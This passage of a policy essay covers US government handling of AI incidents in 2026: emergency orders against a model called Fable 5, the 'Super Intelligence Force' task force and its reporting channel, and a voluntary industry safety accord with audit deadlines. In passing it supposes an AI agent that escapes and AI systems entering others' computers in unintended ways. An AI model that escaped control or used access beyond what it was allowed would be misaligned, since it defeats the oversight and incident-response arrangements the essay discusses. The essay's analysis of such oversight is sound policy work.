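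An expiry date on emergency orders would also help. An order could lapse after 72 hours unless a judge extended it in a closed hearing. The order against Fable 5 arrived at 5.21 pm on 12 June, so the government would have had to show its evidence by the same time on 15 June, or Anthropic could have restored the model. Instead, Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days. The judge would need technical advice, most obviously from an AI security institute. A judge might end an order too early, but the government could return with better evidence.

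### Washington in December 2026

On 4 October President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so it relies on the powers of existing agencies.

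The Super Intelligence Force's recommendations are due 120 days after it adopted its charter on 15 October, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that they should cover how companies now report incidents and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. The Force did not discuss new laws at its first meeting. Two days later, however, Clayton said it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026).

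The part most relevant to a crisis is a channel for developers to warn the government early about breaches and jailbreaks. The Force chose Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, to design it. He knows the companies well, but a developer that is fighting his department in court may hesitate to send its worst news to him first. The channel might work better if a civilian agency received the warnings.

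Separately, the day after the Force's first meeting, three agencies, including the NSA and CISA, published voluntary practices for handling incidents (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). In November the Justice Department set up its own task force against foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who target American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A developer dealing with a stolen model and an escaped agent at the same time might now be unsure which office to contact.

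Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the Force has urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report incidents. Emergent is a software vendor, so this needs confirmation. If true, limiting liability would weaken one motive to delay reporting, but it should not protect a company from the consequences of the accident itself.

The other American arrangement is an accord signed in September by Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok. The companies agreed to use independent auditors and to work to stop their systems from entering others' computers in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord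 is voluntary. On 3 December the companies and the White House set dates, which CNA lists.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms an internal team, hires an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announces a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for those controls are in place. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance |
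| 12 February 2027 | The Force's recommendations reach the president |

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The charge of capture is partly justified, because each company chooses its own auditor and its own board reviews the result. The auditors could still be useful if they report serious findings to the government as well as to the company that hires them. The milestones are also about preventing accidents, and none commits a company to answer officials' questions within a set time or to take part in an exercise with the officials who would ask them. Michael could add both commitments to his reporting channel before February without waiting for Congress.
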